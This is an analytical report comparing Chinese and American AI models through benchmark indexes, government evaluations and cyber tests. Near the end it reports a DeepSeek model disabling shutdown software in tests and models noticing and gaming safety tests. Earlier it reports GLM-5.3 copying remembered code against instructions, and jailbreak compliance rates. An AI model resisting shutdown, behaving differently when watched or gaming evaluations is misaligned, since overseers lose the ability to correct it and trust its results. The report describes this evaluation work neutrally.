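The size of the lead also depends on a model's settings, and so on how much the user is willing to spend. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on the index between its lowest and highest effort levels, while its cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. It scored 58 at the highest level, so it would score about 35 at the lowest. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the same version, which puts the American model 12 points ahead at its highest effort level and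 about 11 behind at its lowest.

Arena turns its users' blind votes into ratings using a formula much like CAISI's, except that each model is compared with another model instead of a task. The probability that one model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings, and 400 points again corresponds to a tenfold change in the odds. The ratings reflect what Arena's users like on the questions they happen to ask, so a clear and attractive answer can win even if it contains a mistake the user can't spot.

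Arena can therefore rank models very differently from the other two. In early July 2026, OpenAI's best model ranked tenth for text in Arena, Google's seventh and DeepSeek's 38th, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within a point of the best model then available.

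By a widely quoted figure, the best American model is 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena. If the Chinese model has a rating of 1,460, the American model has about 1,500. With that 40-point difference, users who see both answers and pick a winner choose the American model about 56% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56.

The 2.7% figure is almost meaningless because the zero on the rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the win rates would stay the same but the lead would shrink to 1.6%. The win rate is a better measure, but it doesn't measure time, and two models that answer everyday questions equally well could still differ greatly on hard research problems. To get a lag in months, someone would have to find when an American model first reached 1,460, using ratings from the same calculation.

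### How far behind Kimi K3 was

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of the three American models was seven weeks old. From these results alone, a reader could easily have concluded that China had caught up.

scaling01 objected to the selection. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agentic work. None tested long documents, cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. The results supported the claim that K3 was comparable to the American frontier in coding, but not that it was the better model overall.

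The lag in months depended on the index and the method:

| Method | ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking, from the next model above | 4.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 1.2 months (Claude Fable 5) |
| Backward-looking, from the next model below | 5.3 months (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 1.6 months (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Backward-looking, from trend lines | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |
| Forward-looking | 8.6 to 11 months | No estimate |

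From preliminary results, scaling01 gave K3 an ECI score of 155.5, just above GPT-5.3 Codex and below GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February, 161 days (5.3 months) before K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March, 133 days (4.4 months) before K3.

Epoch AI later gave K3 a higher score of 157.3. The same data gives GPT-5.3 Codex 156.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6, so K3 is still between them and the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months holds. But the 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores are exactly right, the bottom of that interval puts K3 just below GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025, and the top puts it well above GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag could then be anything from about three months to nearly eight. That range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because an error in estimating a benchmark's difficulty tends to move the scores of K3 and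 its rivals in the same direction.

For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 estimated when China would match Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that had launched on 7 April. The model had no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161. On the trend in China's best models, China would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch. On their own trends, Moonshot would reach it on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the launch, and Z.ai on 31 December.

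These forward-looking figures count from April, when Mythos Preview launched. Counted from mid-July, China's remaining wait is about three months shorter, or roughly five to eight months. The forecast is also quite uncertain. The 90% band around the Chinese trend line reaches 161 between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. That range assumes the estimate for Mythos Preview is right, but the estimate has its own 90% interval of 158 to 166.

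K3's lag on the ECI was about three times its lag on the Artificial Analysis index, partly because the two indexes cover different subjects. K3 led Arena's web design ranking and was at the frontier in writing efficient code for AI chips, but it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The other reason is that the top scores on the Artificial Analysis index are close together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that in late July, Claude Opus 4.8 had 56 points, K3 57, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Claude Fable 5 60. When scores are this close, one or two points can move a model past several months of releases.

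The two indexes are closely correlated. Before any ECI results for K3 were available, scaling01 predicted its ECI from its Artificial Analysis score, adjusting for the fact that one index stops at 100 and the other has no upper limit. The prediction of 158.3 was closer to Epoch's later figure than the 155.5 from preliminary results. But the ECI frontier rises by about 14 points a year, or one point every 26 days or so, so the 2.8-point difference between those two estimates represents more than two months of progress.

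Long extrapolations are even less reliable. Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index are extended, but never do on the ECI. Including Mythos Preview, whose score is estimated, raises Anthropic's rate of improvement on the ECI from 18 points a year to 25, so this one model has a large effect on the forecast.

### Epoch's seven months and four months

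Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and counted how long ago an American model had first scored more than one point higher. The shortest gap was four months. The longest was 14 months, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

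Epoch AI later found that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The earlier estimate of a seven-month lag for China used different rules and a slightly different set of models, so the two figures don't show that China cut its lag to four months. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, but the one with the highest ECI at the end of the later period, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, is closed.

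The estimated lag depends most on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. In the later study, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed one if it was not clearly worse, meaning that it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag was six months. Epoch itself compares the later study with its earlier estimate for open models, which was three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and on that comparison the gap had grown slightly.

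In the same five months of 2026, open models were an average of 8 points behind on the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, three months more than the lag under the generous rule. Switching to the strict rule accounts for two of those three months.

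The remaining month probably comes from the uneven pace of releases. On 30 April 2026, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points in Epoch AI's data, and the leader was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. At 14 points a year, that difference equals 6.6 months. But the top American score rises in jumps, and it had already passed K2.6's level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the strict lag was only 5.4 months. Gemini 3 Pro was less than two points better than K2.6. If the two count as equal under the generous rule, the lag is measured from December, when GPT-5.2 Pro came out, and falls to 4.6 months.

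The strict figure of six months is the better estimate for most purposes. The four-month figure is closer to a lower bound, because it is based on the most recent frontier model that the open models might plausibly have matched. Epoch adds that even its estimates may understate the gap, because of the tuning to public benchmarks and because leading American developers don't always release their best models.

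Epoch's scores for individual models can agree well with other testers' results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI, slightly below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. CAISI also found the two models similar, using different benchmarks.

Epoch has a more recent estimate for cybersecurity alone. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cybersecurity version of the ECI and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.3 is 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (32 to 58), according to IT之家. In August it was three points behind the leader.

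### When the index changes

In August 2026, the leading Chinese models scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the top model overall scored 63. By early December, the scores were 47 and 65. Most of the change came from a new version of the test, so a chart combining these scores would make it look as if Chinese AI had become much worse in four months and the American lead had grown sixfold.

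Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on 6 August. For the same month, its *GLM-5.3 (max)* page lists the Chinese model at 60, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the same score for Kimi K3. The table shows how the gap changed over the year, though its June row covers only open-weight Chinese models.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Leader | Leading Chinese models | Difference |
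|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 | 16 |
| Late July | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5: 61 | Kimi K3: 57 | 4 |
| August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: 60 | 3 |
| Late October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| Early December | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4: 47 | 18 |

The fall from 16 points to 4 between June and July reflects new models, because the version stayed the same. When Kimi K3 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it within three points of Claude Fable 5. Between July and August, however, Claude Opus 5 gained two points and K3 gained three because Artificial Analysis had upgraded the AI models that grade the answers. Neither Opus 5 nor K3 had changed.

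The October revision had a much larger effect. It raised the difference from 3 points to 12, which was 9 of the 15 points added between August and December. The other 6 came after the revision, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7 points more than Claude Opus 5.5 had, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

IT之家 attributes the wider gap mainly to the move to private questions, which removed points that developers had gained by tuning to public ones. This is probably part of the explanation, but the two tests on which it found the gap most glaring are public. On HLE-Diamond, a selection of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. So the subjects and difficulty of the questions must also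 have affected the gap.

The new version is probably a better guide to the present gap, because it is harder to tune models for and the top models' scores are more spread out. But the 12-point and 3-point gaps both depend on the tests used, and a harder set can widen the gap between two models whose abilities haven't changed.

Revisions like this are common. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of the index in 2026 alone. The first, in January, cut the top score from 73 to 50, The Decoder reported. A trend line through scores from before and after that revision would make the best models appear to lose almost a third of their ability.

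Turning the December scores into months requires finding the first American model that would score 47 on version 5.0.1, which means getting results for older American models on that version. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. It places the main language models since November 2022 on one continuous scale, using a method modelled on the ECI.

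Even on this kind of scale, a model's score can change as new results come in. Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 160 in July and 162.5 in the data from the beginning of September, a difference equal to about two months of progress at the frontier. Comparing a Chinese model's score from one release of the data with an American model's score from another can therefore lengthen or shorten the estimated lag by about two months, so both scores should come from the same release.

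## Testing foreign models independently

An outside evaluator can check the scores a foreign developer reports by running its model on other tests, including private ones. Two government bodies publish most of the results. CAISI has evaluated Chinese models at least six times since September 2025, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its first comparisons in July 2026. Security companies and rival developers also test Chinese models, usually only for hacking ability.

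### How an outside test works

To test a model independently, an evaluator first needs its weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ran the model on its own cloud servers. This lets an evaluator know exactly which version it is testing, keep its private questions from the developer, and avoid any filters the developer's own service adds. Using someone else's servers can distort the results. The Israeli firm A Security had to move a DeepSeek model to a different hosting route because of problems in earlier runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

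Hosting a model involves choices that can lower its scores. For example, companies often run large models with less precise numbers to save money. CAISI used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to offer its customers that version. It also used the developer's recommended settings and set the reasoning length to the maximum they allowed.

The evaluator then tries to reproduce a score that the developer has published. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GLM-5.2, it also used a mathematics competition. If the scores match, the evaluator has probably set the model up correctly, so a poor result on another test is more likely to reflect the model's ability. But GPQA's questions are short and multiple-choice, so they wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only when the model works with tools for hours.

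Next, the evaluator gives every model the same token budget and tools, because a model could otherwise score higher by using more tokens or by having better software around it. CAISI's limit for the longer tasks was 500,000 or one million "weighted tokens". Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 0.02. A run that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which one million are new, uses 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens. All the models worked in the same simple agent program, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results.

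Developers often compare models under less uniform conditions. On one coding benchmark in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 and the Claude models ran in Anthropic's coding tool, GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's, and the score for GLM-5.2 came from Z.ai's blog. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort on every benchmark, typically with many more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests.

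Finally, the evaluator adds held-out benchmarks. CAISI built one called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language and the result must pass hidden tests. It also used a private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, though a few outside companies may have seen those tasks. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones DeepSeek did well on.

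### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had estimated the lag at three to six months in its own technical report. The benchmark scores in that report suggested an even shorter lag, since CAISI read them as placing V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

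The table gives some of the scores from this test and from CAISI's July test of GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Access to tasks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71% | 32% | 32% | 39% |
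| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | No result | 46% | No result |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78% | 41% | 44% | 42% |

Three benchmarks account for most of the difference between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. V4 Pro was at most 7 points behind on six of the nine benchmarks that CAISI ran, but 33 to 39 points behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek's report featured none of these three. The result on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the tasks.

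In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. In cyber (hacking and related security skills), it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. CAISI didn't state the lag in months, but GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

The fall from eight months to six doesn't prove that China was catching up. The July results leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and this alone may have shortened the lag. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in May.

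CAISI also tests whether models resist misuse, and the Chinese results have improved. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it helped with all ten exploit-building tasks in a separate test, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these results measure only how easily someone can misuse the model by prompting it.

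Ordinary tests can miss some differences, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a report on Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives an example from the security firm CrowdStrike. When prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. A coding benchmark without such prompts wouldn't detect this.

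### British and joint tests of hacking ability

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. UK AISI also ran longer tests in a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

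UK AISI estimated from these results that the gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The earlier figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing is real. The new range also understates DeepSeek's lag. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was more than seven months.

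The range describes past results, and UK AISI warned that it doesn't predict when open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These two American models, from April 2026, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since UK AISI began testing.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave an early sign of how large those jumps were. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before its weights were due to be released.

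| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks with the most severe outcome | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated network, average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench is a public benchmark that tests whether models can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% through partial credit, without achieving full control on any task. American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

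This assessment is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek one. Because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. Scores on that benchmark can also shift between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report six days later, but that difference is much smaller than K3's 44-point deficit.

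### Tests since August 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a month after Kimi K3, and it was much better at hacking. The company reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its previous model's, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on 30 October and also found that the ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Treating K3's zero as the limit of Chinese ability would therefore have been a mistake within weeks.

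In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic's results fit that estimate. Its report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), says GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, which was about four months older. Anthropic sells competing models and argues that such abilities need safeguards, so it has reasons to stress how dangerous GLM-5.3 is. Barry's estimate for Epoch AI puts the Chinese model further behind, at six to seven months.

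The security company Irregular found a wider gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so these results show that GPT-6 Astra is ahead but not exactly how far.

Chinese models have also beaten American ones on tasks that no model could have seen before. The firm A Security generated new web applications with planted flaws and had seven models look for them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86% per run. The other closed models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, did worse. Each application had 14 flaws, so 93% and 86% differ by only one flaw. A Security tested no Anthropic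 model, and the OpenAI models it tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was no longer OpenAI's best. The firm gave each model leads to work on, so none had to plan a whole attack. The result is good evidence that Chinese models are competitive at this narrower job, but weak evidence of who leads overall.

UK AISI's latest test shows how far the American frontier has moved since Kimi K3. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of the test, including that no human defenders were watching the network and that a configuration error gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended.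 The article mentions no Chinese result, so the test can't update September's four-month estimate of the gap. That estimate shouldn't be treated as the gap in December.

### How tuning to public benchmarks shows up

Tuning a model to a benchmark raises its score more than its underlying ability. The usual sign is a much lower score on a private test than on a public test of the same skill. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, but 34 points behind on PortBench.

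The drop doesn't prove tuning, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% and 41% on these two tests, close to V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. Unless OpenAI tuned its small model in the same way, much of the drop must come from PortBench being better at separating the strongest models from the rest. Two large American models also switched order between the tests in CAISI's July results. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 87% to 81% on SWE-Bench Verified but trailed it by 61% to 78% on PortBench.

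Chinese models' results are also uneven across public tests. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but scored 40% to GPT-5's 74% on a public set of hacking challenges. A weakness at long tasks with tools would explain this unevenness at least as well as tuning would.

Testers can more easily detect when a model relies on memory. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs, then reviewed the records of successful runs. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successes examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed. In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory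 even after testers had explicitly told it not to. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the code in training. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so testers have reason to write new tasks for every model, not just Chinese ones.

A model's performance may also depend on how a question is worded. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. This is a weak sign that Z.ai trained the model on questions in that format. A user who asked the same questions in ordinary words would probably get slightly worse answers.

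In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, considers Moonshot's Kimi K3 brittle and suspects it was tuned to benchmarks. He also thinks UK AISI's results suggest that open models generalise less well, because they lagged further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. UK AISI is more cautious, because it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Distillation could also explain uneven results. The tests suggest that Chinese models did worse on unfamiliar and long tasks, but they are weaker evidence that developers deliberately tuned the models to benchmarks.

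### Objections to the government tests

Outsiders can't check PortBench, even though it strongly affects CAISI's results. In May, CAISI promised to publish a detailed description, but its July report still gave only a few sentences. Some secrecy is unavoidable with a held-out benchmark, but CAISI could release a few sample tasks or let another institute rerun the test. For now, the best check is to compare CAISI's results with those that others get using different questions. Epoch AI, like CAISI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5.

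CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Such statements give readers in China a reason to distrust CAISI, but its estimates don't look slanted. For GLM-5.3, its estimate of the lag in cyber is two to three months shorter than that of Epoch AI, a private research group. For GLM-5.2, it estimated a four-month lag in cyber, which agrees with UK AISI's result on short tasks.

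People who cite the tests can claim more than the results support. Just Security's article says that CAISI has found Chinese models moving closer to the Communist Party's positions with every release, in Mandarin, English and other languages. But CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, about the same as an earlier DeepSeek model, and with only 7% in English, less than the DeepSeek model.

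The cost comparisons are narrow. In May, CAISI compared V4 Pro with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because the others were either much weaker on public tests or much more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. UK AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a model of similar cyber ability. On tasks that both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times V4 Pro's $0.28. Both comparisons are legitimate, but CAISI's is more useful to a buyer who would accept any cheap model of similar overall ability, and UK AISI's is more useful to someone who cares about the cost of hacking.

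Both institutes test American models with some safeguards switched off. CAISI disabled the outer filters that can block a request but left on the refusals trained into the models. Most customers can't use such versions, so the tests overstate what an ordinary user can get. But leaving the filters on would understate the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of tasks in one of Moonshot's coding benchmarks, and Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered the model's score. Switching the filters off is the right choice for comparing what each country can build, but a comparison of what criminals can use should leave them on, which would make the Chinese models look better.

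The institutes may also fail to get the best from Chinese models. UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI used Z.ai's prompt and settings for GLM-5.2, which partly addresses this problem. Equal token budgets also don't account for differences in price. One run in UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so the price of one Claude run would buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. Equal spending would therefore favour DeepSeek more, though repeating a run helps little if the model keeps stalling at the same step.

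### Delays, and whether China tests American models

Government tests are useful for policy only if they come out while people are still deciding whether to use the model. CAISI's delays have ranged from a week to eight months.

| Chinese model | Released | CAISI published | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek's models trailed on almost every benchmark |
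| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but below GPT-5 in coding and hacking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2 overall |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Far behind in hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | About four months behind in hacking |

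According to a Just Security article, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. The article's author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, wants more testing and tougher restrictions on Chinese AI. This is one person's account, but the results' publication date is consistent with it. The author also considers CAISI underfunded and says $60 million a year would pay for regular tests of Chinese models.

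The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major release. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) includes a Chinese translation of the think tank's report. Its introduction calls the report a product of confrontational thinking and urges people to read it critically. CAISI's quickest published test took about a week, and the one for Kimi K3 covered only part of one subject. A 72-hour assessment would probably have to leave out some of the long tests on which Chinese models have done worst.

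Some Chinese researchers test American models. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory included Western models in its assessment of about 20 systems. But unlike CAISI, no Chinese government body appears to publish regular tests of the other country's models or estimates of the lag. In mid-2025, China's self-described counterpart to the Western institutes did not seem set up for testing.

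Public tests of Chinese models by Chinese groups are also rare. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo News, 2026) describes one, which it calls unusual. The Beijing group Fangcun AI, which says it took no money from DeepSeek, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, because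 a model that suspects a test can act more safely but can't solve harder problems as a result.

A Chinese evaluator would have trouble copying CAISI's method because the leading American models are closed. It can't download them, so it would have to send its private questions to an American company's servers. Anthropic also blocks access from China. CAISI and UK AISI could test American models without their outer filters only because they had special versions. Chinese testers have no comparable access, so their results would reflect the filters as well as the models' ability.

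## Allowing for models that have not been released

Published estimates of the American lead usually date each model from its release. Developers have their models before then, and American developers probably hold them back longer than Chinese ones do. The gap between the best models that exist is therefore probably wider than the gap between the best public ones. It could be narrower if a Chinese developer were holding back a strong model.

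On 1 March 2026, the leading public American model was GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 156.2 on the ECI. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for five days. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161, nearly 5 points higher. That gap is about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, and someone comparing only public models that day would have missed it. The size of the gap is rough, because the estimate could be off by several points and the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later tested for publication.

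### Correcting the published gap

To estimate the real gap, add the time the leader held its model before release and subtract the time the follower held its own:

corrected gap = published gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose an American model comes out on day 100 and an equally good Chinese model on day 250, so the published gap is 150 days. If the American staff had already been using their model for 40 days and the Chinese staff theirs for 10, the two models were first in use on days 60 and 240, and the real gap was 180 days (150 + 40 − 10). If the two delays had been equal, the real gap would have matched the published one, however long the delays were.

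The delay between first internal use and announcement is unusually well documented for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April, the day of the announcement, and says that the first early version became available for internal use on 24 February, 42 days earlier. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems, so a few people must have had it slightly before then. But the announced version may have been finished well after 24 February, in which case its own delay was shorter.

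A longer delay is also defensible. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work. The public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. That was 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. Because Fable 5 was a later model, this is how long the public waited for roughly that level of ability, not one model's delay. The delay to add is 42 days if the published gap counts restricted launches as releases, but 105 days is closer if it counts only general releases.

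Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks Z.ai probably releases its models within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this is probably the biggest reason Chinese developers stay near the frontier, because they can keep improving their benchmark scores while the American companies are testing. He thinks SpaceXAI is an exception, much closer to the Chinese pattern. scaling01 also thinks safety testing makes the published gap too small, and suggests that allowing for it could add another month.

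Lambert gives no internal dates for Z.ai, so the follower's delay is a guess, and the correction depends a good deal on it. The table applies the correction to the published ECI gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3.

| Assumed Chinese delay | Corrected gap if the American delay is 42 days | Corrected gap if it is 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 to 6.7 months | 7.8 to 8.7 months |
| One week | 5.5 to 6.4 months | 7.6 to 8.5 months |
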